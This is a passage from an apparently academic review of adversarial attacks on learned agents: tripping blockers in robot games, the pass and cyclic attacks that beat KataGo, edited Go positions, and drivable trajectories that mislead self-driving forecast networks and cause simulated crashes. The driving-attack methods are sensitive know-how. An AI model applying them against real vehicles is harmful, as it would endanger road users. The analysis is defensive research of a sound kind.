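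On this evidence, having more controllable dimensions probably helps an attacker, but their number is a poor predictor of how well a particular attack will work. The number of joints is weak evidence of which postures an adversary can hold without losing, how much the victim relies on watching it, or how well the attacker searches.

### A retrained runner and a tripping blocker

If a victim loses because it has never faced such an opponent, an obvious remedy is to train it against that opponent. Gleave and colleagues trained one runner for another 20 million steps against only the adversary, and another for the same number of steps against the adversary in half of its games and a normal blocker in the rest. Both became robust to that adversary, whose win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. The runner trained against only the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. The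 runner with mixed training lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, about nine percentage points more than before.

The researchers then repeated the attack against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. But they won differently, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runners were "meaningfully more robust", while allowing that they may have other undiscovered weaknesses.

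Tripping a runner may not count as fooling it. The fall is an error, since a person who saw a body on the ground would step around it, but the runner was fooled only if what it observed caused the error. With the original adversary, the observation did cause the error, because the runner did far better when it could not see its opponent. One could mask the retrained runner's view of the tripping blocker in the same way. If the runner then got past the blocker more often, seeing the blocker must have misled it. If it fell just as often or more, the blocker would be an ordinary obstacle that the runner fails to avoid.

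In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied errors that clearly come from physical obstacles. Their attacker can only rearrange objects before a robot starts work. For example, the attacker puts something heavy on top of an item that the robot will pull away while clearing a desk. The hazard is real, and the camera shows the arrangement correctly. As a control, the researchers placed the heavy object beside the item at the same distance, which looks just as unusual but is harmless. Five robot policies took hazardous actions in 83.4% of the trap scenes on average. The robots mostly carried out nearly the same sequence of actions as in a safe layout. People shown a sample of the scenes recognised the hazards with high accuracy.

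These robots failed because they kept behaving as usual after someone had changed what that behavior would lead to, whereas the sighted runner failed because an observation changed its behavior. An attacker can cause both kinds of failure through the environment, and both matter for safety, but only the runner's case bears directly on whether an agent can reach inputs that a network misreads. The tripping blockers look closer to Liu and colleagues' traps, and are better evidence that retraining closed off the original route than that a second one exists.

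An adversary can also win while barely affecting the victim's decisions. Guo and colleagues report that their method sometimes exploits game rules that favour one side. A high win rate therefore does not measure how often the victim was fooled, yet most later work reports win rates and seldom repeats the masked control.

### Stronger attackers

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave adversaries information from inside the victim's network. They used a football simulator in which each agent controls a team of 11 players and receives simplified images of the pitch. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained four kinds of adversary against them. The first kind saw only the game. At every step, the second also received the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, the third also received the activations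 of the last layer of the victim's network, and the fourth received all of these.

All three kinds of adversary with inside information did better than the one without. The two that saw the victim's activations did best, matching after 5 million training steps what the ordinary adversary reached after 50 million, though 5 million is still a lot of training. Reading the victim's network makes searching the reachable states faster, and during play it lets the adversary prepare for the victim's next move. It doesn't add to the reachable states, because it gives the adversary no new moves. Casper and colleagues also count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, so some of the gain may come from simply playing football better.

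The same doubt applies to *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to write the adversary's reward. In each of four rounds, the model generated four reward functions, the researchers trained an adversary on each, and the model used the results of the best one to write the next set. They then trained the adversary further, with extra reward for misleading the victim at moments when a bad action would do the victim the most harm. In the same three humanoid games, this method succeeded in 65% of sumo games, 85% of games of You Shall Not Pass and 91% of penalty kicks, compared with 37%, 51% and 68% in their own runs of Gleave and colleagues' method. In three simulated driving tasks it succeeded 54% to 60% of the time, compared with 27% to 33%. But the sumo reward also encourages the adversary to stay upright, control the ring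 and unbalance its opponent, all of which are part of wrestling well.

In a side experiment, they forced the victim to act at random in a limited number of states, and compared states that their method had picked out as critical with the same number picked by chance. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed in 52% of games with no interference, 57% with randomly chosen states and 79% with the critical ones. An opponent cannot force a victim's actions, but the result suggests that it can do much of the damage by confusing the victim at a few well-chosen moments rather than for a whole game.

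### Bystanders as attackers

In all of these games the adversary is the victim's opponent, so the victim has good reason to pay attention to it. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent with no part in the contest could also fool the victim. They added neutral units that cannot directly harm the victims' army to small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the victims fight an army run by the game's software. They also added extra cars to simulated traffic.

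The attackers had no access to the victims' rewards and observed only part of the scene during play, but they received the victims' final outcome at the end of each episode. Peng and colleagues trained a second network to divide that outcome into a reward for each step, and the attackers learned from these rewards. In a battle between two armies of eight soldiers, training with two attackers took 2 million episodes with the per-step rewards and 18 million with a conventional reward.

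In a duel between two soldiers, the victim's win rate fell from 100% to 4% when the bystander followed its adversarial policy. With armies of eight, it fell from 95% to 8%, and with mixed armies of ten, from 96% to 0%. On a simulated highway, three hostile cars among three victims reduced the victims' success rate from 100% to 12%. At a crossing, three hostile cars reduced a single victim's success rate from 72% to 28%.

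These are large effects for agents with no official role, but their cause is less clear than in the robot games. The StarCraft victims had trained beside bystanders that moved at random, so they had never met one that moved with a purpose. The researchers ran no masked control, and a neutral soldier can stand in the way, just as a car can block a lane or cause a crash. Some of the failures are probably mistakes the victims made because of what they saw, while others may be due to obstruction, and the win rates do not separate the two. Retraining worked here, but it made the victims much worse at normal battles. In one test, it raised their win rate under attack from zero to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

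## Adversarial play against superhuman Go engines

The robots in those simulated games were among the best of their kind, but they moved much worse than people do, so their failures might only reflect weak training. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack in Go, a board game in which engines trained by self-play are far stronger than any human. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available engine at the time. On each turn, the attacker can only place one stone on an empty point or pass, just as KataGo can.

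### Capture, life and scoring

Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is *alive*, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group is *dead* if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does. Players usually leave dead stones where they are, since capturing them gains nothing.

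Two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them. Each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point that only their stones surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Engines that play each other automatically often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip the removal step and count every remaining stone as alive. White can then lose all the empty points around a single hopeless black stone inside a large white area, unless White captures the stone before the game ends.

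### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network has two main outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo can play without search by picking its move directly from the policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked is about as strong as a weak professional when it plays this way.

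KataGo normally uses both heads to guide a tree search. The search starts from the current position and adds future positions one at a time to a tree of possible continuations. To decide where to add the next one, it walks down the tree, and at each of KataGo's own turns it follows the move with the highest

average value + α · (policy probability) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

The average value is the mean estimate over the positions already examined after that move. N is the number of positions in this part of the tree, n is the number that come after the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. KataGo then usually plays the move it has examined most. The researchers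 estimate that it plays at a superhuman level beyond about 128 visits per move.

During self-play, the policy head learns to predict the move the search will choose, and the value head learns to predict who will win.

### Training an opponent for one engine

As in the robot games, the researchers froze the victim and trained an adversary that could make only ordinary moves. But this adversary could also run the victim's network on any position, without seeing its weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

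The adversary trained on games against KataGo but learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. In self-play, an engine's tree search can predict the opponent's replies from the engine's own policy head, since the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead queried KataGo's network on KataGo's turns and sampled a reply from the resulting probabilities. This directly applies the earlier formula for a frozen victim. The attacker can sample from π(b | s) at will, so it can plan through the victim's replies, whereas the robot adversaries had to learn the effects of such replies by trial and error.

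The method assumes the victim plays without search, so it overestimates how often a searching victim makes mistakes. A more exact version runs a full search for the victim at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's search tree. With 600 positions in that tree and 4,096 visits per victim search, one move could take about 2.5 million evaluations, so the researchers mostly used the simpler method.

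The researchers started the adversary from random weights, partly so that it would look for weaknesses rather than become another good Go player. A random network loses nearly every game against a strong engine, which gives it little to learn from. They therefore trained the adversary first against early, weak versions of KataGo, which its developers publish, and moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. In the later runs, they also raised the victim's visits step by step. The adversary's network stayed small, needing about 1/48 as much computation per position as the strongest victim's.

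### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Its training took about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary claims one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo passes before capturing them, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the large areas where the adversary's stones remain.

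Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After KataGo's last move, the value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

This weakness is very easy to find in some versions of KataGo. The researchers wrote a player that chose legal moves at random and answered a pass with a pass whenever that would win. It won every game against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, which again played without search. Such simple players did much worse against the strongest network, though one that played random moves near the edge won 45% of its games as White.

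Many Go players thought the result was an artefact of scoring. In the forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several argued that KataGo would have won the published games under any rules that people use, and that it passed because it had correctly judged the adversary's stones to be dead. One of the researchers replied that they had used rules KataGo was trained on, and that its network receives the rules as part of its input. KataGo's version of Tromp-Taylor removes dead stones only where the surrounding groups would survive any number of unanswered moves, which was not true in the published games. One critic checked this definition and withdrew the objection.

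Other participants accepted that KataGo had blundered but thought it unimportant. One pointed out that such positions may be very rare in training, and that the network's initial output need not be right when search can correct it. Search does correct it here. When the adversary used the model of its victim that took less compute, it won only 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits. With the exact model, it won 88% at 8 visits but 8% at 16. Neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits.

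The reply about training rules settles whether KataGo made a mistake, but not what its value head had learned to track. The research organisation FAR AI, where several of the researchers worked, acknowledges on its page *Pass attack* that the high estimate is "in a way" right, since KataGo could easily have captured most of the stones. The estimate is wrong about the result under the rules in force, though right about who holds the better position. The attack also depends entirely on one part of the environment dynamics, the lack of an agreement about dead stones at the end of the game. With such an agreement, KataGo could pass in the same positions and win.

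### The cyclic attack

The researchers patched KataGo to find out whether it had a weakness that did not depend on passing. The patched engine may pass only if it has no legal move outside territory that is already completely secure. It won all 1,000 games against the pass adversary. The researchers then trained a new adversary against it, using about 14% as much computation as was used to train KataGo.

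| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures each come from only 50 games, so their margins of error exceed ten percentage points. But even the lower end of the range is remarkable, because KataGo at 10 million visits plays far better than any person and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

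The games against the unpatched engine matter because the patch introduced a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so both should leave it alone. The patched engine cannot pass in these positions, so it eventually has to move there and lose the stones. Another adversary in the project learned to set up this situation, and it lost to the unpatched KataGo. The cyclic adversary beats both versions about equally often, so its wins do not depend on the patch.

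FAR AI's *Game analysis* goes through a game its adversary won against KataGo, with comments by Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team. KataGo played Black at 1,600 visits, and by move 9 it estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. From move 20 the adversary built a small square group that was dead by normal standards in one quarter of the board, and KataGo's stones came to surround it. From move 74 the adversary began surrounding those stones in turn, which took more than a hundred moves. By then KataGo's moves had formed a ring, a group that loops round the adversary's small group and joins up with itself. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with a simple move, which Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo played elsewhere, could no longer save the ring, and lost by 83.5 points.

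The attack seems to need a large board. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it builds rings, and wins, only on boards of at least 12 by 12. A smaller board may not have room for a ring, a small group inside it and a wall outside. If so, the game's dynamics keep the adversary from reaching the positions that fool the network. The evidence is weak, because only 11% of the adversary's training games were on boards smaller than 12 by 12. The pass adversary won on boards of every size.

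### Beating KataGo without playing good Go

Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to ordinary players, whom KataGo beats. They would not have counted beating KataGo by simply becoming better at Go as an attack, because it would reveal little about fooling inputs. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, defeated both adversaries, winning the two published games against the cyclic one by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

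The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict the humans' replies. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since its attacks also worked poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

The scores also fit this explanation. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* shows eight games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. Good players usually beat each other by much less. The adversary gives up most of the board while it prepares the ring, so it either captures the ring and wins easily or fails and loses nearly everything.

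The adversary's wins also put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, two perfect players who swap colours equally often would average 0. The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so it averages 0.973 − 0.027, and KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. The true figure could be higher, because a better adversary might exist. Nobody can compute it exactly, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states.

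Timbers, Bard and colleagues developed a similar way to estimate exploitability at about the same time, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They also freeze the victim and train an opponent whose tree search uses the victim's policy. In Go, their opponent won 90% of games against a private copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero when AlphaZero played without search, and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that, at 800 visits, this victim was between the level of a top-300 human player and slightly stronger than the best human. They extend the method by sometimes simulating the victim's search as well, starting with older versions of the victim, and testing victims at up to 10 million visits.

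Two teams had beaten two separately written engines, which suggests to Wang and colleagues that the weakness comes from this style of training and not from a programming error. In their post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, they call the two exploits distinct. A commenter asked how they knew, since Timbers and colleagues discuss Go only briefly and do not describe how their opponent wins. The result from Timbers and colleagues shows that a second engine was exploitable, but not whether it had a different kind of weakness from the first.

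### Other engines and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which simulated 80,000 continuations per move. FAR AI's *Transfer* notes that a weaker ELF network with the same amount of search had consistently beaten several of the world's top 30 players. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it was often wrong about its opponent's next move.

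The low percentages could mean that the other engines judge rings better, or only that they are less likely to play the moves the adversary has prepared for. An experienced player who had watched both the adversary and people use the attack supported the second explanation in a comment on the researchers' post. According to this player, the adversary has memorised particular sequences that lead KataGo to form a ring, and other engines play different moves.

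A human attacker can adjust when that happens. Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Playing under normal conditions on KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the server's top-ranked KataGo bot, which had no connection with the researchers. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The attack can therefore beat Leela Zero far more often than the 6.1% of games the adversary won.

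Cyclic attacks have since worked against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*. Later attempts to remove the weakness start from the observation by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) that novices can easily learn to defend against the attacks.

The amount of search needed to find an attack gives less protection if people can easily learn the result. Finding the cyclic attack took about a million games, but a person could learn the strategy from a modest number of game records. Pelrine did not have the victims' weights or their networks' outputs. An attacker who can practise on one engine may therefore need very little access to the next.

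### How much search protects

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every continuation and never make a mistake. The adversary wins less often as KataGo's visits increase, which shows that realistic amounts of search also help, but the decline could have other causes. More search makes KataGo less like the opponent that the adversary trained against and predicts. It might also lead KataGo to form fewer rings without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one.

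They therefore tested KataGo on fixed positions. Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last point in each where it could still have won. The positions had fairly clear right and wrong moves. KataGo found a right move in none of the ten positions at 1,600 visits, two at 5,000, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. So more search improved its judgement of rings, but in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

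The search formula may partly explain why the amount of search needed can rise so steeply. For example, if the policy head gives the crucial move a probability of 0.1% and another move 99.9%, and the value head rates the two as equally good, about one visit in 1,000 goes to the crucial move. If the danger appears only after two such moves in a row, about one visit in a million reaches it, and if it takes three, about one in a billion does. A wrong value estimate keeps the search from correcting this sooner, because every continuation seems to win until the search reaches the capture.

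The adversary learned to set traps that the victim had to look further ahead to avoid. After about 220 million training steps, it could beat the strongest network playing without search, mostly by capturing large groups that were not rings, but it won almost no games when that network used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps it mainly captured rings, though it still did poorly against search until nearly 500 million. Its traps then became longer. The researchers sampled 25 wins by an earlier version against a victim with little search and 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at 10 million visits. The victim's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it in the first sample and 8.4 moves before it in the second.

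The adversary lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position but then mistakenly let the ring escape. When the researchers had it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them, while the hardest took 100,000. The win rates in the table therefore probably understate how often an attacker could win with a better model of the victim, even if it could reach only the same states.

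### A false estimate of victory

The output of KataGo's value head is the closest thing to a goal feature in these experiments, because it is a learned estimate of something in the environment and the search favours moves that raise it. In games against the cyclic adversary, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

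Sometimes the victim's estimate of its chance of winning swings back and forth before the capture. In another game in FAR AI's analysis, where KataGo used 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250, above 99% on move 254, below 1% on move 266, 99% on move 268 and below 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

Some of those confident estimates were false only as forecasts. In the game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo could have won by correct play until move 189. A high estimate before then was a fair judgement of the position but a poor forecast of how KataGo would fare against this opponent. Once KataGo has missed its last chance to win, a high estimate is wrong both as a judgement and as a forecast. The interval in which it is wrong in both ways averaged six to eight moves in the sampled games and contains the clearest false activations.

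KataGo's value head is trained to predict the winner of a game between two copies of KataGo. If both copies miss the same capture, the owner of the ring goes on to win, and a high estimate of the owner's chances is correct for that game. The value head may therefore have learned to predict its target quite well in such positions, even though the target differed from the result good play would produce. Wang and colleagues do not test this. They think the pass adversary's victim erred because the positions were very unlike those in its training.

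In the pass games, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score before the game ended with a mean squared error of 3.18, against 49,742 for KataGo's network. The typical errors were therefore about 2 and 223 points. A network of this general design can evaluate these positions accurately if it has trained on them, so KataGo's error does not come from a limit on what such networks can represent.

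For the argument about goal features, the games show that ordinary actions can push a learned estimate nearly to its maximum when the thing it estimates is absent. But the adversary chose those actions to win. It got no reward for raising KataGo's estimate, and the overestimate helped it only because KataGo then failed to defend.

### Looking for the error inside the network

Wang and colleagues then looked for the part of KataGo's network that misjudges rings. They compared pairs of almost identical positions, one with a complete ring and one in which they had broken the ring by recolouring or shifting one or two stones. The change did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, and had little or no effect on the score. For some pairs, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

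The network has about 40 main layers, and each layer of the version the researchers studied has 256 *channels*, grids with one activation for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board between the complete and broken rings. Earlier layers showed no similar pattern. The same channels stood out in a position composed by hand, in one from a human's game against KataGo and in one based on a game by the adversary. As a control, the researchers made an equally small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels did not react unusually. The channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions, which is further evidence that they are connected to the weakness.

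This finding is more specific than the analysis of the robot victims, which found unusual activity but no particular feature behind it, but it still leaves the cause open. The overall size of activations already differed between the original and retrained networks at earlier layers, especially around layers 21 and 22, so the channels at layer 26 may only pass on an earlier error. The comparison also uses only a handful of positions, which the researchers picked or built themselves.

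The researchers also did not change these channels to see whether the evaluation changed, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels in the maze agent. Without that step, it is unclear what the channels represent. They might represent "this group is safe", in which case they are falsely active when the ring is about to die. Or they might represent that a group is ring-shaped, which is true in those positions, and the error might arise in how later layers use that information. In the pair where the ring was actually safe, the same channels differed again, but more faintly. The researchers suggest that this is because the group was safe with or without the ring, but the fainter difference is consistent with both interpretations. The experiments demonstrate false activation only in the value head's output, and its source inside the network is still unknown.

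## What an attacker loses when limited to feasible behaviour

The cyclic attack shows that an opponent can fool KataGo using only legal moves, but it doesn't show how much easier it would be to fool it by editing the board. To measure how much an environment's rules limit an attacker, researchers would have to attack the same network once by editing and once by acting, and keep everything else fixed. Some experiments on traffic forecasts come close to this, but the available attacks in Go differ in too many other ways for this comparison.

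### Two extra stones on a Go board

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked Go engines by editing game records. They added one black move and one white move to a position from a recorded game, so the same player was still to move. They looked for additions that changed nothing important on the board but made the engine misjudge who was winning or choose a losing move.

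In a photograph, a change too small to see can't alter the correct label. In Go, a single stone can decide the game, so the researchers needed another way to tell whether the edited position was equivalent to the original. They used KataGo with 800 visits as a judge. Let V(s) be its estimate of the chance that the player to move wins from position s. The edited position s′ counts as equivalent if the same player is to move and

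|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

Each added stone must also be *meaningless*, which means that adding it alone changes V by no more than 0.1, and it must lie in territory that one player already controls. The judge also considers the move that was best before the edit, because it might make the same mistake as the engine under attack. A move counts as losing if it lowers the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points according to the judge. The engine must also have chosen a good move before the edit, and that move must still be good afterwards.

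Without search, two added stones made four different engines misjudge the winner in 98% to 100% of games and choose a losing move in 92% to 97%. The researchers then gave KataGo 50 visits per move and tested it on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. Its estimate of the winner went badly wrong in 58% of these games, and it chose a losing move in 68%. (The paper's abstract attaches the 58% to losing moves.)

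A game counts as a success if the search finds one such position in it, among about 600,000 candidates. The percentages are therefore evidence that fooling positions exist close to ordinary games, but not that KataGo is likely to meet one. The mistakes are mostly real. Three amateur players quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of 100 examples. They also recognised all the losing moves that engines chose without search, and 70% of those chosen with search.

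These positions are hard to reach mainly because, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, the edited record implies a move KataGo would not have chosen. The engine under attack always makes the first of the two added moves. In a variant with only one added stone, the engine has either placed that stone itself or passed in the middle of the game. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer engines into these positions.

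The implausible move record also contributes to the error. Lan and colleagues found that the engines often chose badly because they relied too much on the last move. To reduce this, they averaged the network's move probabilities over the actual record and a reordered one in which older moves came last. For KataGo without search, this lowered the success rate of attacks that added one stone from 84% to 58%, but of those that added two stones only from 100% to 89%. The order of moves therefore explains some of the effect, and might explain more than these figures suggest, because the averaging still gives the misleading record half the weight.

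In Go, the cyclic adversary usually wins even when KataGo uses far more than 50 visits, but this doesn't show that acting is more damaging than editing, because the two attacks aren't comparable. Lan and colleagues could add two harmless stones and needed only one bad move or estimate, while the cyclic adversary can reshape the whole board but has to win the game. The results show that some positions that fool KataGo can be reached by an opponent and others practically cannot, but they don't measure how much an attacker loses by following the rules.

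### How a vehicle model limits a driver

A self-driving car uses a trajectory prediction network to forecast where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The network's main input is the vehicles' recent positions, so an attacker can influence the forecast by driving one of them along a slightly unusual path. For example, the network might predict that a car staying in its lane is about to change lanes, and the self-driving car might then brake hard.

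An editor could shift each recorded position separately. A driver can only accelerate, brake and steer, and the positions follow from that. Attacks that respect this use a simple model of a car. At each step the driver chooses an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. With speed v, heading θ, position (x, y) and a time step of Δt, the next values are

v′ = v + a·Δt

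θ′ = θ + v·κ·Δt

x′ = x + v′·cos θ′·Δt

y′ = y + v′·sin θ′·Δt

The attacker calculates how each acceleration and curvature affects the forecast error, adjusts them to increase the error, and cuts back any value that exceeds what a car can do. Under this model, a car could drive every path the search considers.

Whether a car can physically produce a given change to its recorded positions depends on how often the network samples them. Suppose a car is moving at a constant speed and the attacker wants to shift one recorded position forward by 10 cm without changing the others. If the positions are 0.1 seconds apart, the car has to accelerate at 10 m/s², brake at 20 m/s² and accelerate at 10 m/s² again, all within 0.3 seconds, which an ordinary car can't do. If they are half a second apart, the same shift needs only 0.4, −0.8 and 0.4 m/s², which is gentle driving.

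### Better limits and better searches

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of attack. The attack kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of each dataset's average, and moved no position by more than a metre. Across ten combinations of networks and datasets, the average forecast error rose by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast shifted by more than half a lane's width. In one case study, a false lane change would have made the self-driving car brake at 12 m/s², harder than its software normally allows.

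They did not test the attack without these limits, but they measured another way that having to act weakens it. The network makes a new forecast at every time step. Someone editing its inputs could give it a different past each time, but a driver has to mislead every forecast with the same path. On one dataset, an attack on a single forecast raised the average error by 239%. When one path had to mislead every forecast for three seconds, the increase was 142%, and the share of shifts larger than half a lane fell from 54% to 22%.

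Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, argued that limits taken from a dataset are too loose. The highest acceleration in nuScenes, a widely used collection of urban driving data, is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. When they repeated the attack by Zhang and colleagues, 9% to 14% of its paths turned more sharply than a car can. They then corrected the limits and also tried their own method, which searches through a vehicle model. For a network called AgentFormer, which also received a map, the average forecast errors were:

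| Attack | Average error | Paths that break the turning limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 0% |
| Limits from the dataset | 2.34 m | 10% |
| Same search, corrected limits | 1.88 m | 0% |
| Search through a vehicle model | 3.39 m | 0% |

Most of the apparent protection from vehicle dynamics came from a poor search for attacks. Correcting the limits removed about 90% of the extra error, but the attack through a vehicle model added about three times as much error as the original attack, and none of its paths broke the limit. The other three networks showed the same pattern. The older method shrinks the whole edit until every limit holds, so one impossible step can shrink the edit even when the rest of the path is drivable. Some of the new method's advantage came from freedom to change where the car ended up. When the car's latest position and motion had to stay the same, the error was 2.23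 m.

Cao and colleagues also connected the forecasts to two planning programs and ran 150 traffic scenes. When the self-driving car followed a single plan for six seconds, it crashed in 26 scenes with one planner and 10 with the other. When it made a new plan every half second, it crashed in 12 and 7. The other cars followed recorded paths and could not swerve or brake to avoid it, which may have raised these counts. The study shows that drivable attacks can cause crashes, but it did not count crashes for an attacker who edits positions directly, so we cannot tell how much restricting the attacker to drivable paths reduced the harm.

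### One network under increasingly strict limits

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of editing and driving. They attacked one network, Trajectron++, on 1,024 left turns that 16 people drove in a simulator. The network received 1.2 seconds of past positions and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. Every version of the attack could shift the past positions by at most 0.9 m.

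| Attack | Average forecast error | Average acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions edited directly | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions edited within limits from the dataset | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Vehicle model | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Vehicle model, later path kept near the original | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The edited paths would need accelerations of about five times gravity. The limits from the dataset made little difference, which the researchers think is partly because the data include crashes, which widen the range of allowed values. Editing probably produced such impossible driving here partly because the positions were only 0.1 seconds apart.

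For the last row of the table, Schumann and colleagues also kept the car's later path close to the original turn, so that the driver still did what the network failed to predict. Without this constraint, a driver who wants to turn left but look as if they are going straight on could approach in a way that leaves the car unable to turn. The car would then go straight on, and the forecast would be correct.

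This extra condition reduced the average error to 0.250 m for the attack designed to maximise it, but that figure understates what an attacker can do. Under the same conditions, an attack aimed at the error in the final forecast position raised the average error to 0.581 m. The first attack had shifted past positions by at most 15 cm in a typical scene, although the limit was 90 cm. Its search evidently missed stronger attacks that the constraints allowed.

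The collision results were very different in another version of the attack, where the attacker's later path hits the self-driving car while the forecast still resembles an ordinary turn. This put the cars on a collision course in 73.6% of scenes with direct editing, 70.9% with limits from the dataset and 72.3% with the vehicle model, so the dynamics gave almost no protection. The researchers don't report a collision rate for attacks that keep the later path near the original.

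The attacker in this case hardly needs to alter the past positions the network receives. With the vehicle model, the largest shift in a past position averaged only 7 cm. The driver approaches almost normally and then takes a different path, which no forecaster could reliably predict from the approach alone. The collisions are therefore weak evidence that the network misread its input, though they still matter for safety.

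Later work continued to use vehicle models. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several other attacks that search for feasible but dangerous driving. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) describes Schumann and colleagues' method as the only available one that is realistic and preserves the attacking car's original behaviour.

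An attacker doesn't always need to see inside the network. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker learns only whether a forecast has shifted by more than a chosen amount. The search starts from a strongly altered path that misleads the network and moves it gradually towards the original, as long as it still misleads the network. The search ignores vehicle dynamics, but an attack counts as successful only if the final path also passes a check with a vehicle model.

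Between 41% and 81% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the network and dataset. The 41% was for a version of Trajectron++ that received a map; without the map, the rate on the same dataset was 78%. Some attacks failed because no car could drive the path, but others may have failed for different reasons, so vehicle dynamics stopped at most 19% to 59% of attempts. Li and colleagues aimed for a sideways shift of 2 m and got average shifts of 2.0 to 2.3 m. These averages mostly reflect the target, so they don't show how large an error a drivable path could cause.

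### Edits that look like the real environment

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) restricts the attacker differently. The attacker edits the victim's observations directly, but the sequence has to look like one the environment could have produced. Otherwise the victim might detect the attack and switch to a safe backup.

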